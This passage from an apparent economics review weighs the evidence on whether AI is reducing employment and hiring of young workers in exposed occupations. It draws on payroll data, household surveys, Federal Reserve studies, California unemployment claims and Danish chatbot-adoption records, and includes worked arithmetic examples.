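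According to the dashboard page, last updated on October 21, 2026, employment of young women fell over the past year by 5.4 percent in the most exposed quintile and by 3.6 percent in the least exposed. Employment of young men fell by 3.1 percent in the most exposed quintile and rose by 1.1 percent in the least exposed. Because young women's employment fell in both quintiles, AI exposure explains less of their recent decline than it might explain of men's.

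If young people's employment in exposed jobs fell by 4.3 percent a year, it would be about 25 percent below its 2022 level by mid-2030. That is half the loss Amodei said AI could cause in entry-level white-collar work by then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no forecast and say the pattern could accelerate, stabilize or reverse.

### Hiring and departures

Employment in a group can shrink because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave, and the ADP data suggest that reduced hiring is the cause here. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what layoffs caused by AI would produce. But hiring rates in the two groups of occupations diverged after 2022.

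A change in hiring quickly affects the number of workers aged 22 to 25 because people leave that age group every year. Suppose a firm has 100 workers in this age range, 25 of each age, and none of them quit. Each year 25 turn 26, and the firm hires 25 new 22-year-olds. If it hires only 20 a year instead, it has 95 young workers after one year and 80 after four, although nobody has lost a job. Its older workforce hardly changes in that time. A hiring freeze unrelated to AI would have the same effect.

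Young people's employment in exposed jobs in the ADP sample has fallen by about 3 percent a year since 2022. In the example, hiring about an eighth fewer people each year than needed to keep the number of young workers steady would be enough to cause that decline. In *AI 2027*, hiring of new programmers has "nearly stopped" by July 2027. If the firm in the example stopped hiring, its number of young workers would fall by a quarter in the first year. So far the ADP data show a reduction in entry-level hiring that is large by ordinary standards but far smaller than the one in the scenario.

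### Jobs in which AI replaces or assists

If AI is causing the decline, the decline should be worse in jobs where people use AI to do the work for them than in jobs where they use it as an assistant. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data on conversations with Claude from the Anthropic Economic Index to jointly estimate how an occupation's employment growth varies with automating use, complementary use and overall use. The table gives some of their results for November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points. The last two columns show how much growth differs when each kind of use is one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the difference between an average occupation and one well above average.

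| Age | Most exposed quintile compared with least exposed | More automating use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The automation column is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously be concentrated in jobs that people delegate to a chatbot. The effect in that column is large for the youngest workers, shrinks with each older age group, and remains when the researchers use newer data on Claude.

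The evidence on complementary use is weaker. The estimates for workers under 41 are too small to distinguish from zero, and with the newer Claude data the estimate for the youngest group turns slightly negative. Some of the classifications are also odd. In the March 2025 data, registered nurses and general maintenance workers are among the occupations with the most complementary use, but their employment probably depends much more on demand for health care and repairs than on Claude. So it is reasonable to say that young people are doing badly in jobs where AI automates work, but not yet that AI helps them in jobs where it complements work.

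A more direct test would compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. ADP's records do not identify firms, so the researchers compared states by their use of Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. The decline varied similarly by region, from 21 percent in the West to 7 percent in the South. But states that adopted AI early differ from others in many ways, including how many technology companies they have, so this comparison adds only a little evidence.

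Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which is learned from books and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which takes practice. For example, a new accountant knows the tax rules but may not know how to tell a client bad news. To test this, they had a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much of each kind of knowledge they require. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older people's grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for older workers holds up among occupations with similar shares of graduates, although the explanation depends more on the result for young workers.

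### Pay

In the ADP data, young new hires' pay after inflation shows no clear relationship with AI exposure, though lower demand for beginners might be expected to reduce starting salaries. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. These pay differences are small compared with the gap in employment.

Firms may be reluctant to cut advertised salaries and find it easier to hire fewer people, at least for a few years. Stable pay is also weak evidence against the idea that young people have simply lost interest in exposed jobs, because firms would then have had to offer more to attract them. But base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed occupations, so part of the adjustment could be missing from the data.

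### Why total employment barely moves

Employment in the whole ADP sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed quintile grew by about 4 percent when one counts all ages. A 19 percent gap among beginners is compatible with this because they are such a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of those in the study's sample worked in the two most exposed quintiles. Together these figures imply that young workers in exposed jobs were only about 4.2 percent of all employees:

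- The actual decline of 11 percent in this group lowered total employment by 0.11 × 4.2, or about 0.5 percent.
- The full shortfall, 21 jobs for every 100 at the start, comes to 0.21 × 4.2, or about 0.9 percent.

The larger figure works out to about a quarter of a percentage point a year over more than three and a half years. Meanwhile, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the same exposed quintiles grew by about 10 percent, which more than made up for the loss. Total employment would therefore look much the same with or without an effect on beginners, so its stability is almost no evidence against one.

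### Comparison with the American Community Survey

The firms in the ADP sample differ from US firms as a whole. They are larger than average, with few below ten employees, and a larger share of their workers are in highly exposed occupations. Their employment also grew by 6.3 percent, compared with 3.1 percent nationally, perhaps because a firm has to survive for more than five years to be included. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated part of their analysis with the American Community Survey (ACS), a large yearly Census Bureau survey meant to represent the whole population.

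Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one. In the ACS, it grew 2.2 points less, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The ACS alone is therefore consistent with no gap, but even the largest gap in its interval is far smaller than the ADP figure. Restricting the ACS to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, only reduces the difference to 1.9 points.

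The next table breaks this down by sector. A negative gap means young people's employment grew less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap in ACS, points | Gap in ADP, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods production | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
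| Trade, transportation and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| All full-time employees | 100% | 100% | −1.9 | −13.2 |

In professional, information and financial services, the ADP and ACS estimates agree closely. This is probably the strongest result in the study, because the ACS is independent of ADP and these are the industries where one would most expect AI to matter. The close match is partly luck, since the ACS interval is wide, from −35 to −7 points, but even a 7-point gap is noticeable.

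The two sources disagree most in education, health and public administration. In the ACS, young people's employment there fell by 12 percent in the least exposed occupations and rose by 13 percent in the most exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think part of this comes from a change in the Census Bureau's survey weights. The survey counts each respondent as a certain number of people, and the bureau revised those numbers for 2024 after improving its estimates of immigration. If every respondent counts equally, young people's employment in the sector's least exposed jobs rose by 5 percent instead of falling, and the sector's gap shrinks from 24.5 to 11.2 points. For the economy as a whole, the same change raises the ACS gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points. About 9 points of the difference between the two sources remain unexplained.

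ADP's different mix of industries explains little of the remainder. Reweighting its five sectors to match their ACS shares would reduce the ADP gap by only about 2 points. The researchers are particularly concerned that young people may have found work at firms outside the sample. If large, established firms hire fewer junior analysts while small and new ones hire more, the ADP data would show a loss that did not occur nationally. This is possible because applications to start new businesses have been well above their pre-pandemic level, although some evidence suggests that start-ups built around AI employ fewer and more senior people. A Census Bureau study by Tucker finds a gap in the same direction in government records, which makes it less likely that the gap exists only among ADP's clients.

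For the whole economy, a gap of a few points by 2024 is easier to defend than a gap of 13 points. However, the ACS comparison ends in 2024, and by mid-2026 the gap in the ADP data, measured the same way, had reached 20.5 points.

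## Household surveys of employment and job finding

Payroll records cover only people who have jobs. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, also covers people who are looking for work or have stopped looking. Its sample has around 100,000 people. Interviewers contact them in four consecutive months and, after an eight-month break, in four more, so researchers can see when someone finds or loses a job.

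In June 2026, 5.7 percent of 22- to 27-year-olds with at least a bachelor's degree were unemployed, compared with 4.1 percent of all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that the rate for recent graduates was 5.6 percent early in the year, up 1.6 points in three years. In a ZipRecruiter survey, 47 percent of recent graduates said AI had affected hiring in their field.

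Some economists who use the CPS to check whether AI is affecting the labor market find no sign of disruption, while others find that people in AI-exposed occupations have more trouble getting work. Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes for different groups.

### The mix of occupations

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, exposed occupations should shrink relative to others. The Budget Lab at Yale and researchers at Brookings look for this with a dissimilarity index, which measures how much the distribution of workers across occupations has changed since a starting date:

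index = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share of workers now − share at the start|

Suppose 40 percent of workers are clerks, 35 percent are nurses and 25 percent are drivers. Three years later the shares are 36, 38 and 26 percent. The changes are 4, 3 and 1 points, which add up to 8, and the index is half of that, 4. This means 4 percent of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. Without the halving, the formula would count each switch twice, once in the occupation that shrank and once in the one that grew.

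Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after the introduction of computers and the internet, and that the faster change began before AI was in wide use. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* adds that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Unemployed people were also no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

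The Budget Lab has kept updating the analysis. Fortune (2026) quotes a report from early in the year that still found stability across the economy. In June, *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) described AI's effect as similar to that of the internet in its early days.

The Brookings researchers conclude that AI's path so far looks more like "AI as Normal Technology" than *AI 2027*. The index can't support that conclusion, because it would probably look much the same today whichever view was right. Even in *AI 2027*, the trouble so far would be mainly among junior software engineers, who are too few to move an index of the whole workforce.

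The index would also miss most of what the ADP payroll study found. If a firm hires a 40-year-old programmer instead of a 23-year-old one, the mix of occupations doesn't change. The young workers missing from exposed jobs in the ADP data amount to about 0.9 percent of all employees. Even if all of them had gone into less exposed occupations, the index would have risen by at most 0.9 points in three and a half years. The Brookings researchers acknowledge this limit and compare their method to an alarm that would detect a burning house but might miss a small fire on the stove.

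### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs*, published in August 2025 by the think tank Economic Innovation Group, compares unemployment rates across quintiles of AI exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, the rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and by 0.94 points in the least exposed.

They then looked for displaced workers whom the unemployment rate would miss because they had left the labor force or changed occupations. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labor force, and the share who did so had been roughly flat since 2022. Exposed workers were changing occupations less often than before the pandemic, and fewer of them than in 2018 were moving to less exposed jobs. Among young workers and recent graduates, unemployment had risen slightly in both exposed and less exposed jobs.

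These results were reassuring in 2025, but newer data have weakened them. SIEPR reran the unemployment comparison with data into 2026 and found that the rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 points for the most exposed quintile and 0.85 points for the least exposed. The difference between the two increases had shrunk from 0.64 points in early 2025 to 0.08 points, because unemployment rose by almost half a point among the most exposed workers and hardly changed among the least exposed. SIEPR interprets the similar increases as a sign of a generally weaker job market. That is reasonable for the whole period, but the change since early 2025 is what one would expect if AI had recently begun to affect employment, or if office work had slumped for some other reason.

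The choice of exposure score also affects the results. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's main score, from Felten, Raj and Seamans, measures how closely AI applications relate to the abilities an occupation requires. It ranks genetic counselors and financial examiners near the top and dancers near the bottom. Four alternative scores gave broadly similar results, but two of them showed a small relative rise in exposed workers' unemployment between 2022–23 and 2024–25. The rise was about 0.2 points with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which the ADP study also uses, and 0.3 points with another score built by a language model.

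*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), an Anthropic study, measures exposure to AI by what people already use Claude for at work. A task counts fully if Claude does it automatically and half if Claude only assists. By this measure, Claude covers 75 percent of a computer programmer's tasks and none of a cook's. The study compares the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who have no measured exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

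Massenkoff and McCrory also estimated the smallest effect their method could detect, which few other studies do. It is a relative increase in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. A "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 percent would be easy to see. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, unemployment would reach 43 percent in the exposed group and 13 percent nationally.

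A quarter of the US labor force is more than 40 million people, so with a threshold of 1 point, AI could have put about 400,000 of them out of work without producing a clear result. The comparison group is also far from ideal, because the exposed workers earn 47 percent more than the unexposed workers and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed workers, who mostly had to do their jobs in person. A shock unrelated to AI can therefore easily create or hide a gap between the two groups.

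Massenkoff and McCrory found that among people aged 22 to 25, unemployment in exposed occupations stayed flat but hiring declined. Each month, about 2 percent of young people start a new job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate has held steady. The rate for exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point, and the two rates diverged mostly in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the relative decline is 14 percent, which is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such decline.

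The 14 percent drop in the CPS is close to the drop in hiring, about an eighth, that would be enough to explain the fall in young people's employment in the ADP records. Two very different sources therefore suggest a similar slowdown, though the CPS estimate is imprecise. Unemployment can stay flat despite such a drop because young people who don't get an exposed job may take a different one, keep their current one or go back to school.

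### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied 22- to 25-year-olds who had left school and whose highest degree was a bachelor's, the group that many people expected AI to hurt first. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because new graduates enter the job market in those months, and their unemployment is normally almost 2 percentage points higher than during the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu also thought 2026 might be the first summer in which enough firms used AI for an effect to be visible.

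Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young college graduates in 2026. Their unemployment rate rose in June and began to decline in July and August, as it usually does. It did not rise significantly relative to the previous four years, to older college graduates, or to young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks, whom the official rate leaves out. Including these "sidelined unemployed" adds nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but it still shows no significant increase in 2026.

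This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market, but weaker evidence against a slow decline. Suppose AI had added 0.5 points to graduates' unemployment rate in 2023, 1 point in 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026. Unemployment in summer 2026 would look only 1.25 points worse than the average of the four previous summers, because AI had already affected three of them. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop also counts as employed, so the unemployment rate would not reflect a rise in such cases.

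Using young people without degrees as a comparison group raises a similar difficulty. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the cause of rising unemployment over the past three years, because the rate has risen for both young graduates and young people without degrees, and graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The argument has some force, but a weak economy usually hurts less educated workers more, so if both groups fared equally badly, something else may have been hurting the graduates.

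Within the graduate group, Fairlie and Wu did find somewhat higher unemployment in 2026 in occupations where people can work remotely. Remote work and AI exposure overlap heavily, so it is hard to know which of them matters.

### Slower job finding

Unemployment can rise without any increase in layoffs. If a share s of workers become unemployed each month and a share f of the unemployed find jobs, the unemployment rate settles at about

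s / (s + f)

If 1 percent of employed people become unemployed each month and 24 percent of unemployed people find work, the unemployment rate settles at 4 percent. If the job-finding rate falls to 20 percent, the unemployment rate rises to about 4.8 percent, and the average search takes five months instead of a little over four.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a November 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak finds that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are not leaving or losing their jobs any faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones.

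In August 2025, the St. Louis Fed reported larger increases in unemployment in AI-exposed occupations, while Eckhardt and Goldschlag reported the opposite that same month. CFO Brew (2025) quotes the bank's researchers as saying that the country "may be witnessing the early stages of AI-driven job displacement".

Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) give the most detailed account in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They sort workers by their occupation's exposure to AI and by how often job advertisements in their industry ask for AI skills, a rough measure of adoption. About 24 percent of the labor force is above average on both. This group includes software developers, lawyers and accountants, and it normally has low unemployment because its members seldom lose their jobs. Since language models arrived, its unemployment rate has risen more than that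 of other groups. Its rates of job finding and of direct moves between employers have fallen more than in other groups, while its rate of job loss has changed about as much.

Ahn and Carollo estimate that AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain without a boom or a recession, by about 0.2 percentage points. They call the estimate very uncertain. Actual unemployment rose by 0.7 points between November 2022 and May 2026, so AI would account for less than a third of the increase. They also see recent signs that job finding is recovering among the most exposed workers, which would be unexpected if better models were steadily reducing demand for them.

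Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), economists at the Richmond Fed, reached a similar figure using a different method. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* divides people by how firmly attached they are to work. About 55 percent of the population is almost always employed, and another 14 percent is strongly attached to work but becomes unemployed more often. From November 2022 to September 2025, the monthly chance of an unemployed person finding a job fell by 13 percentage points in the almost-always-employed group and by 2 points in the strongly attached group. In the Great Recession, the declines were 19 and 10 points, so the recent weakness is unusually concentrated among people with stable careers.

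The 13-point drop does not measure AI's effect, since the almost-always-employed group includes many people in jobs with little exposure. But Borovičková and Macaluso also find that the rate at which people leave unemployment has fallen most in exposed occupations since 2023. Their follow-up, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), splits the overall decline between July 2023 and March 2026 among groups of workers. People in less exposed occupations account for roughly half of it and people in more exposed ones for at most about a third. So even if AI explains the whole decline among exposed workers, the weak job market mostly has other causes.

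It may not explain all of that either. The Richmond economists conclude that AI is the main cause because the gap between exposed and less exposed workers opened after 2023. They note one earlier gap of this kind, in the early 2000s, and attribute it to the spread of personal computers. But the dot-com boom also collapsed then, and an ordinary slump in technology hiring would have hurt many of the same workers. Their exposure score is also based on the text of AI patents and predates ChatGPT, so it is not well suited to identifying what language models do.

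According to Nemecek, earlier research at the Cleveland Fed found that young graduates' job-finding rates have been declining since 2000, and that their unemployment advantage over high school graduates recently shrank to its smallest since the late 1970s. The newer studies have to separate any effect of AI from this decline, which began long before AI. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that people with at least four years of college are still underrepresented among the long-term unemployed, but by a shrinking margin. The overall long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025.

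### Young people who never get the first job

*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, Dallas Fed, January 2026) studies people aged 20 to 24 and divides occupations into thirds by AI exposure. The most exposed third's share of this age group's employment fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, a relative decline of about 5 percent. Employment was steady or rising for young people in other occupations and for 25- to 55-year-olds at every level of exposure.

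Atkinson and Yamco trace the decline to a change in job finding among people who had been outside the labor force, such as students. When young people start looking for work, some find a job within the first month and never appear in the survey as unemployed. The share who go straight into a highly exposed job has fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, while the share who go into the least exposed jobs has held steady. Layoffs did not cause the decline. According to Atkinson and Yamco, slower job finding among the unemployed did not cause it either, since it had weakened about equally for everyone. They also compared the pattern with earlier business cycles and found that it was not typical of a downturn.

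They estimate that even if everyone missing from exposed jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. They also caution that education or some other trait of exposed occupations could be responsible. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, a Dallas Fed article from September, Smith (2026) is more confident that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

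### Which disagreements are real

The table compares the main results. Unless it gives an age, the study covers workers of all ages.

| Study | Outcome | Compared groups | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | Mix of occupations | Today and earlier technologies | Since November 2022 | Slightly faster change, which began before ChatGPT |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Unemployment | Most and least exposed fifths | 2022 to early 2025 | Up 0.30 and 0.94 points |
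| SIEPR | Unemployment | Same | 2022 to 2026 | Up 0.77 and 0.85 points |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Unemployment | Most exposed quarter and unexposed workers | Since ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | New jobs, ages 22–25 | Exposed and unexposed occupations | Since ChatGPT, against 2022 | 14% relative fall in exposed occupations |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment of graduates, ages 22–25 | Older graduates and young people without degrees | Summer 2026 against the previous four years | No significant rise |
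| Kaymak | Unemployment and job finding | More and less exposed occupations | Since late 2022 | Larger rise in exposed jobs, especially for the young |
| Ahn and Carollo | Unemployment and job finding | Four groups by exposure and adoption | November 2022 to May 2026 | Larger rise where both are high |
| Borovičková and Macaluso | Leaving unemployment | More and less exposed occupations | July 2023 to March 2026 | Exposed workers explain at most a third of the fall |
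| Atkinson and Yamco | Employment and entry into work, ages 20–24 | Thirds of occupations by exposure | November 2022 to September 2025 | Lower in the most exposed third |

Several of these results are compatible. The mix of occupations can stay stable while young people get fewer AI-exposed jobs, because older workers fill the same occupations. Unemployment among all recent graduates can follow its normal summer pattern while those who wanted exposed jobs settle for other jobs. None of the studies that track layoffs or other departures finds that they have increased more in exposed jobs than in other jobs.

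The Dallas and Cleveland results look harder to reconcile. Kaymak finds that unemployed people from exposed occupations are taking longer to find work, but Atkinson and Yamco find nothing unusual about job finding among the unemployed and trace the decline to people entering from outside the labor force. One way to test the conflict is to ask whether less hiring into exposed jobs could produce both results.

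A drop in hiring could produce both the Cleveland and Dallas results because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, not the job they want. Suppose firms hire fewer programmers. An experienced programmer who loses a job needs five months instead of four to find another, so the CPS counts an unemployed programmer for an extra month, which is the Cleveland result. A computer science graduate who used to work in a café also fails to find a programming job. The CPS counts this graduate as an unemployed café worker, or as an employed one if they return to their old job. Neither outcome raises unemployment among programmers, but fewer young people go straight from college into programming, which is the Dallas result.

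Comparisons based on people's last jobs probably understate any effect on beginners, because a graduate who can't find work in an exposed occupation can be counted as unemployed in a less exposed one. Many beginners have no last job at all. Ahn and Carollo found that unemployed people without a usable occupation, nearly all of them new to the labor force, account for about 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in unemployment since November 2022. They estimated these people's exposure from that of similar workers with little job history, and their conclusions hold whether or not they include these people. But nobody knows what jobs these people were hoping to get.

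Atkinson and Yamco avoid the problem by not using unemployed people's last occupations. They presumably classify people by the job they find, while the Cleveland and Richmond studies classify them by the job they left. A laid-off programmer who becomes a teacher has found work under both methods, but counts as an exposed worker only in the Cleveland and Richmond studies. Atkinson and Yamco's data end in September 2025, before much of the recent rise in exposed workers' unemployment that SIEPR's update shows.

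This explains most, but perhaps not all, of the conflict. If firms are hiring fewer people into exposed jobs, unemployed applicants should have more trouble finding work, as new graduates do, but Atkinson and Yamco saw no sign of that. Someone could settle this by repeating their analysis with data through late 2026 and sorting the unemployed both ways. Until then, the Cleveland result deserves more weight for unemployed people, because the Federal Reserve Board and Richmond studies also use later data and find the same pattern. The Dallas result is better evidence about first jobs.

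The St. Louis Fed's findings on young people are compatible with both. According to Higher Ed Dive, the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than 2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, mainly because more of them were unemployed, not because they had left the labor force. A student who looks for work and doesn't find it in the first month becomes unemployed, so fewer direct moves into work would lower the employment rate by raising unemployment.

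The Richmond and Dallas economists also measure new entrants differently, which may be why they seem to disagree about them. Borovičková and Macaluso, the Richmond economists, find only a modest decline in job finding among new entrants and set them aside. Their entrants are people of any age who are already unemployed, and they count finding any job as success. Atkinson and Yamco, the Dallas economists, count young people who go directly into particular kinds of jobs. A graduate who gives up on accounting and becomes a waiter would count as finding a job in the Richmond study, but would not count as entering accounting in the Dallas study.

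The studies disagree about unemployment among all exposed workers, even though they measure the same outcome in the same survey. Kaymak finds that it has risen more than among other workers, as do Ahn and Carollo. SIEPR finds that it has risen slightly less, and Massenkoff and McCrory find no significant difference. The choice of exposure score probably explains part of the disagreement, since Eckhardt and Goldschlag's result changed direction when they used the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which Ahn and Carollo also use.

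The amounts in dispute are small, though. If the whole rise of 0.2 percentage points in Ahn and Carollo's estimate of the natural rate of unemployment came from the 24 percent of workers with high exposure and adoption, unemployment in that group would be about 0.8 points higher than otherwise. That is below the 1-point increase that Massenkoff and McCrory could detect, so their result does not contradict Ahn and Carollo's estimate.

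Economists also disagree about what would have happened without AI. Less exposed workers normally suffer more when the economy weakens, as Ahn and Carollo point out, so if unemployment rises equally among more and less exposed workers, something besides a general slowdown may be hurting the more exposed group. An example would be a rise from 3 to 3.8 percent in exposed jobs and from 6 to 6.8 percent in less exposed ones. SIEPR's figures look very much like this example, so they are weaker evidence against an effect of AI than they first appear.

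Studies disagree about unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory find that it is flat, while Kaymak finds that it has risen especially fast. Kaymak's study came out eight months later, and the two may differ in which occupations they treat as exposed, but neither difference clearly explains the disagreement. The evidence on hiring is more consistent. Massenkoff and McCrory find that fewer young people are starting jobs in exposed occupations, and Atkinson and Yamco find the same using different exposure scores and age groups.

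## Government records and studies of firms that adopt AI

The Current Population Survey includes so few beginners in any one occupation that random variation can hide a real change in hiring or look like one. Records that employers must file with the government cover nearly everyone with a job, so small samples aren't a problem. But these records don't show who uses AI, so some researchers have identified firms that adopted it and compared them with firms that didn't.

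### Employers' wage records

In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which are compiled from employers' wage records. Because the indicators give workers' industries but not their occupations, Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by AI exposure and followed workers aged 22 to 24 in each. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, young people's employment fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth and held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring.

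The wage records include new and small firms, which the ADP payroll study largely misses, so young people moving to such firms can't explain this decline. Tucker also found the link between exposure and lower youth employment in most sectors, while the American Community Survey showed it clearly only in professional, information and financial services.

By early 2025 the hiring rate in the most exposed industries had largely recovered, but the rate is hires divided by employment, so it can recover even if fewer people are being hired than before. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 20 a quarter, its rate is 20 percent. If it later has 88 young workers and hires 17.6 a quarter, its rate is 20 percent again, although it is hiring 12 percent fewer people.

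The timing makes the drop in hires harder to attribute to AI, because it came immediately after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firm had reorganized its work around a chatbot. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, but other changes in late 2022 could have had the same effect. Tucker finds a sudden drop compared with older workers in the same industries, and also some evidence that the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

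*Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) uses the Census Bureau's Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes data to compare graduates of college majors more and less exposed to AI, before and after late 2022. It scores each major by the occupations its recent graduates used to enter and how exposed those occupations are to AI. The September 2026 version reports that graduates of the most exposed majors had initial employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower. Part of the decline came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

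Sorting people by major keeps graduates in the comparison even if they never get a job in an exposed occupation. That could explain why earnings fell in this study even though the ADP study found no clear link between AI exposure and new hires' starting pay. If employers in exposed occupations hire fewer beginners but pay them as much as before, the average graduate of an exposed major earns less.

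The study of majors measures how much worse these graduates did but doesn't identify the cause. A slump in technology hiring would hurt many of the same majors. Some of the graduates who weren't working may also have gone to graduate school, which would lower the employment rate without adding to unemployment.

### Unemployment insurance claims in California

California has a much faster source of data. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, count new claims for unemployment insurance each month and sort them by the AI exposure of the claimant's occupation. In September 2026, the latest month available, claims from highly exposed occupations rose modestly but stayed within their recent range. The three-month average fell by 4.4 percent, to about 49,900, when the researchers defined exposure by what AI could do. It fell by 9.1 percent, to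 about 65,300, when they defined it by observed use. (An average can fall while the latest month rises if the month that drops out was higher than the one that replaces it.)

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers through May 2026, and these workers' share of all claims was not significantly higher than before the pandemic. But claims from college-educated workers in exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and have stayed elevated, while the trend for less exposed workers hardly changed. Exposed workers' claims also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were unusually high in the information and professional services industries.

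These are some of the few signs of increased job loss in AI-exposed work. But they come from the places and industries where technology companies were already laying people off after the pandemic hiring boom, so the claims alone are weak evidence that AI was responsible.

The tracker is better suited to detecting mass layoffs than a hiring freeze. A new graduate without enough past earnings can't claim unemployment insurance, so employers could stop hiring beginners without adding any claims. But if AI displaced experienced office workers on the scale that Amodei described, the tracker could show it within weeks.

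### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Government records become more informative when researchers can link them to actual AI use. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked the two in Denmark for 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. They worked with Statistics Denmark, which can reach every Dane through a digital mailbox. In late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces reported whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employer encouraged it. About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use, and only 6 percent prohibited it.

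The researchers then linked each respondent's answers to monthly government records of their earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024. For the workplace analysis, they could also follow colleagues who had not answered the survey, including people who had since left.

Comparing users and non-users directly would be misleading. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who didn't use chatbots and had no encouragement. But they had earned about that much more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters:

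effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

If adopters' pay rises from 109 to 114 and other workers' pay rises from 100 to 105, both groups gain 5, so the estimated effect is zero. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Researchers can check this assumption by looking for a pre-trend, a difference between the groups that was already developing beforehand. Adopters' earnings were growing slightly faster before chatbots arrived, and the pooled estimates adjust for that.

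The estimates for earnings and hours are close to zero and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the first version of the study, ruled out effects above 1 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day. One reason may be that 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

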